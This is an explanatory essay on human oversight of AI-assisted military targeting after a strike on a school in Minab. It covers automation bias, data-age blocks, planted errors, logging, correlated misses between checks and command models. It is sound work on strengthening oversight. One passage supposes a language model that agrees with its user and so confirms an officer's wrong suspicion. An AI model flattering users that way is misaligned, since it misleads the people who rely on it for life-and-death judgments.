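Gaube and colleagues also classify oversight by how much of the system it covers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, which is the approving officer's job. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the software, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. An officer who rejects one outdated target has done real-time oversight well but has left the rest of the database unchanged. The Trump administration weakened outside scrutiny of US forces by firing inspectors general, Allam reports.

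Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They would ask who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. Armed forces could answer the last question by counting how often reviewers refuse a recommendation and how often they turn out to be right.

### What each measure costs

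| Measure | Who took part in the main studies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the machine's | Online volunteers, veterinary radiologists | A full look at every case, including easy ones |
| Display the age and source of data | Instructor pilots, using a related display | Staff to record dates and sources |
| Block approval when data are stale | Hospital clinicians, using a related block | Delays to sound targets |
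| Plant known errors | Volunteers; airports also use the method | Reviewers' time, and safeguards to keep fake targets away from weapons |
| Test people and software together | Radiologists; military crews, without published error rates | Extra crews and repeated trials |
| Practise the manual task | Airline pilots | Training hours and slower work |
| Keep detailed logs | Military crews, through accident inquiries | Secure storage, and staff to read the logs |

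### Looking before the machine answers

An officer who sees the label "rocket store" before opening the picture will tend to look for rockets. An officer who records a judgment before seeing the label can compare it with the software's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and similar ones on 199 people online in "To Trust or to Think" (2021). Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion with an explanation straight away, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

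In "Who Goes First?" (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. People can evidently become attached to their own first answer too. In terms of the error formula, recording a reading first may raise both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs they wrongly overrule. This is easier to accept for planned targets than in air defence.

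The West Point cadets also answered before seeing advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so that experiment can't show whether the order helps soldiers. The radiologists took no longer overall when they answered first, but a targeting officer who now glances at a label would take longer. If an unaided look takes six minutes, 1,000 targets need 100 hours of work. A commander short of staff could require unaided looks only for targets in built-up areas, plus a random sample of the rest.

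### Showing old data and refusing to use it

A date on the screen is useful because records become outdated at a fairly predictable rate. If one building in 100 changes its use each year, about 10 percent of ten-year-old records will be wrong. In a list of 1,000 targets, that is nearly 100 errors, compared with at most ten if every record is less than a year old. The ten-year figure is realistic, since The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

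The closest experimental evidence is about a machine's confidence, rather than the age of its data. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots use a decision aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

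People learn to click past warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Commanders reportedly did much the same with alerts about stale intelligence before Minab. A warning may therefore need to stop the process rather than just appear on the screen.

In a randomised trial with 1,981 hospital clinicians, published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested software that almost completely blocked orders combining two drugs that interact dangerously. Clinicians who faced the block dropped the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

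A similar block in targeting software could stop a fixed site from being sent for approval unless someone had checked a picture taken in the past 30 days. It would need an emergency override that requires a named senior officer to give a reason. The age limit would also have to vary by target, because a month-old picture of a factory may be fine while an hour-old picture of a missile launcher is useless.

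A record's age should be measured from when the satellite took the picture, not from when someone last reviewed the entry. Otherwise, repeated reviews that never lead to an update, like those of the Minab building, could make a very old record look recent.

### Planting errors and testing the team

An armed force can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss unless it already knows where some of the errors are. Airports solve this by having software insert pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners must report these threats, and the software then displays a message that the threat was fictitious. A targeting staff could mix known civilian buildings, wrongly labelled as military, into the list of proposed targets.

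Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Reviewers of accurate software also see few wrong outputs, and planted errors increase the number.

A useful measurement takes a fair number of cases. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 40 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 28 to 54 percent. With 400 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about five points either way. At ten minutes each, those 400 cases would take 67 hours, or a little over three hours for each member of a staff of 20. The staff should also review targets known to be valid, because someone who rejects everything would otherwise get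 a perfect score. The system must also remove every fake target before it can reach a weapon, and the danger of missing one is serious enough that this measure should be used only in exercises at first.

Researchers have to test the people and the software together to learn whether an arrangement works better than the one it replaced, because catching planted errors doesn't prove that it does. Kristina Lång and colleagues ran such a test in a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with 80,033 women, and published early results in 2023. Software sorted the X-rays by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 when two radiologists read every X-ray without AI. They also did 44 percent fewer readings and raised no more false alarms.

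The published DASH results do not answer that question for military crews. A targeting trial could compare crews with the software, crews without it, and the software alone, using sites whose real purpose investigators already know. It would need more crews than a demonstration and would probably take months, compared with two weeks for a DASH event. That is a small effort given that the military uses the software for thousands of strikes.

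### Keeping the skill and the evidence

Experience helps people catch a machine's errors, but experienced people still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, every group classified about 80 percent of the X-rays correctly. When they were wrong, the figure fell to 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists and 46 percent for very experienced ones.

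Manual practice is a way to keep that experience. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still fly by hand reasonably well, but had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Staff who rely on targeting software may similarly need to practise identifying buildings more than operating old equipment.

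Skills may fade quickly when people work with AI. After four Polish hospitals introduced AI for finding growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found at least one growth in 22 percent of examinations, down from 28 percent before. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported this in 2025, but their study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. The US military has less targeting skill to lose. Jack Shanahan called targeting a moribund career field that withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

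Logs are the one measure on the list with a clear track record in the military. Without the tapes from the USS Vincennes, investigators would have had to rely on the crew's mistaken memories. A useful log for targeting software would contain the data and warnings on the officer's screen, the software's version and recommendation, and how long the officer looked before deciding. Investigators could then tell whether an officer ignored a warning or never received one.

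The US military seems to lack such records for at least some strikes. A spokesperson said it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular attacks, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If it can't tell whether an attack used AI, it can't measure how often reviewers caught the AI's mistakes. Someone also has to order an investigation that uses the records. After Minab, Cohen reported, leaders held off ordering even the standard intelligence review.

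### What Central Command changed

Since the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September report that draws on Bloomberg's coverage. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise strikes. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself.

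Whether the new check makes strikes much safer depends on how often it fails on the same targets as the old one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of wrong targets that the two checks miss, and *r* the correlation between their misses. Then

chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checks each miss 20 percent of targets and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of targets get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 percent do. If they always miss the same targets, 20 percent do, and the second check adds nothing.

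Programs often fail on the same inputs even when different people write them. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Large language models have a similar problem. "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

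For CENTCOM, the source of the data probably matters more than the software. A second program, like a second human reviewer, adds little if it uses the same database entry and the same old picture. It has a real chance of finding the mistake if it uses a new picture or a public map. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. CENTCOM's use of open-source intelligence is therefore the most promising of the changes. It isn't foolproof, because public maps are incomplete in many places, and an enemy who knew about the check could mark an arms depot as a school.

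The extra work of checking targets that software flags as possibly civilian looks manageable. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian, and the software flags nine of those but also 5 percent of the other 990. Analysts would get about 58 flags, fewer than one in six of them correct. At half an hour each, checking them would take 29 hours, which 20 analysts could finish in an hour and a half. But after dozens of false alarms, analysts may stop taking the flags seriously. Public accounts don't make clear whether a flag now blocks approval or remains a warning that a hurried commander can dismiss.

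Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. That is a sensible precaution against software spreading its own mistakes, but someone has to enter each correction. An analyst could therefore recognise a school in Maven and reject it as a target, but leave the wrong entry in the database for the next user.

### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people treat opaque autonomous systems rather like dogs, at least at first. A dog handler can't explain how the dog recognises explosives, but knows from long practice when it is reliable and when it is tired or distracted. The handler is also responsible for where the dog goes and what it does there. Wood wants the same clear line of responsibility for AI, and hopes that people will eventually work with such systems as collaborators.

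Drawing on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood separates trust in a machine's performance (whether it is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A weapon could hit enemy vehicles reliably without taking account of nearby civilians. Such a weapon might suit an army fighting another army but not a peacekeeping force. By this reasoning, a handler would need training for a particular system in a particular kind of mission, not just a general course on AI.

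Dog teams usually pair one person with one animal for a long time. That could work for a few large drones or ground robots, where a trained handler would learn how each machine behaves. But it would lose much of the labour saving, because a swarm of 100 drones would need 100 handlers.

Maven fits the model much less well. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and training each of them for ten weeks would take about 19,000 years of working time. They all share one system, and developers have made dozens of changes to it since February, so what a user learned in January may no longer be true. The military could instead train a few hundred specialists and require one at each headquarters that approves targets, which would keep the best part of the model with far less training.

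The comparison with dogs also shows a risk of close partnership. Lisa Lit and colleagues (2011) had 18 detection dogs and their handlers search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers had told handlers that in some rooms a paper marker showed where a scent was. Handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, and every alert was false. Either the dogs picked up on their handlers' expectations or the handlers saw alerts that weren't there. A language model that tends to agree with its user could similarly mislead an officer by confirming what the officer already suspects.

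### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that "meaningful human control" suits only simple, closely supervised machines, and that as machines do more by themselves, the person's role should move from control to command. The paper's model is mission command, which dates back to the 19th-century Prussian army and which many Western armed forces say they use. A commander explains the purpose and the desired result, decides how much risk to accept, and lets subordinates work out the details. With machines, a commander would set the goal, roles and constraints beforehand, then monitor progress instead of directing each action.

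General rules cope with speed and large numbers of targets much better than individual supervision does. US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). One rule, such as a ban on striking any fixed site without a recent picture, can apply to all of them. People can write such a rule well in advance, as they can for automatic air defences.

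Commanders need limits that still work when the machine misidentifies a target. An order never to strike a school would not have saved the one in Minab, because the database listed the building as military. A limit on the age of pictures might have saved it, because that rule doesn't depend on the label being right.

Machines also differ from human subordinates. Mission command relies on mutual trust and on people who understand the commander's purpose well enough to depart from the plan when the situation changes. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A lieutenant who arrived at a supposed naval base and found children playing there would stop despite orders, whereas a missile following coordinates would continue. Software would stop only if someone had given it a way to recognise the problem.

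Monitoring is supposed to catch problems that commanders did not foresee in their orders, but it can lag far behind the strikes. At Minab, even the first stages of the damage assessment took up to a week, while the bombing went on. If commanders set a bad limit, the same mistake could recur many times before anyone notices. They could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what would make them pause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Without such a rule, the commander who set the limits also decides whether they have failed.
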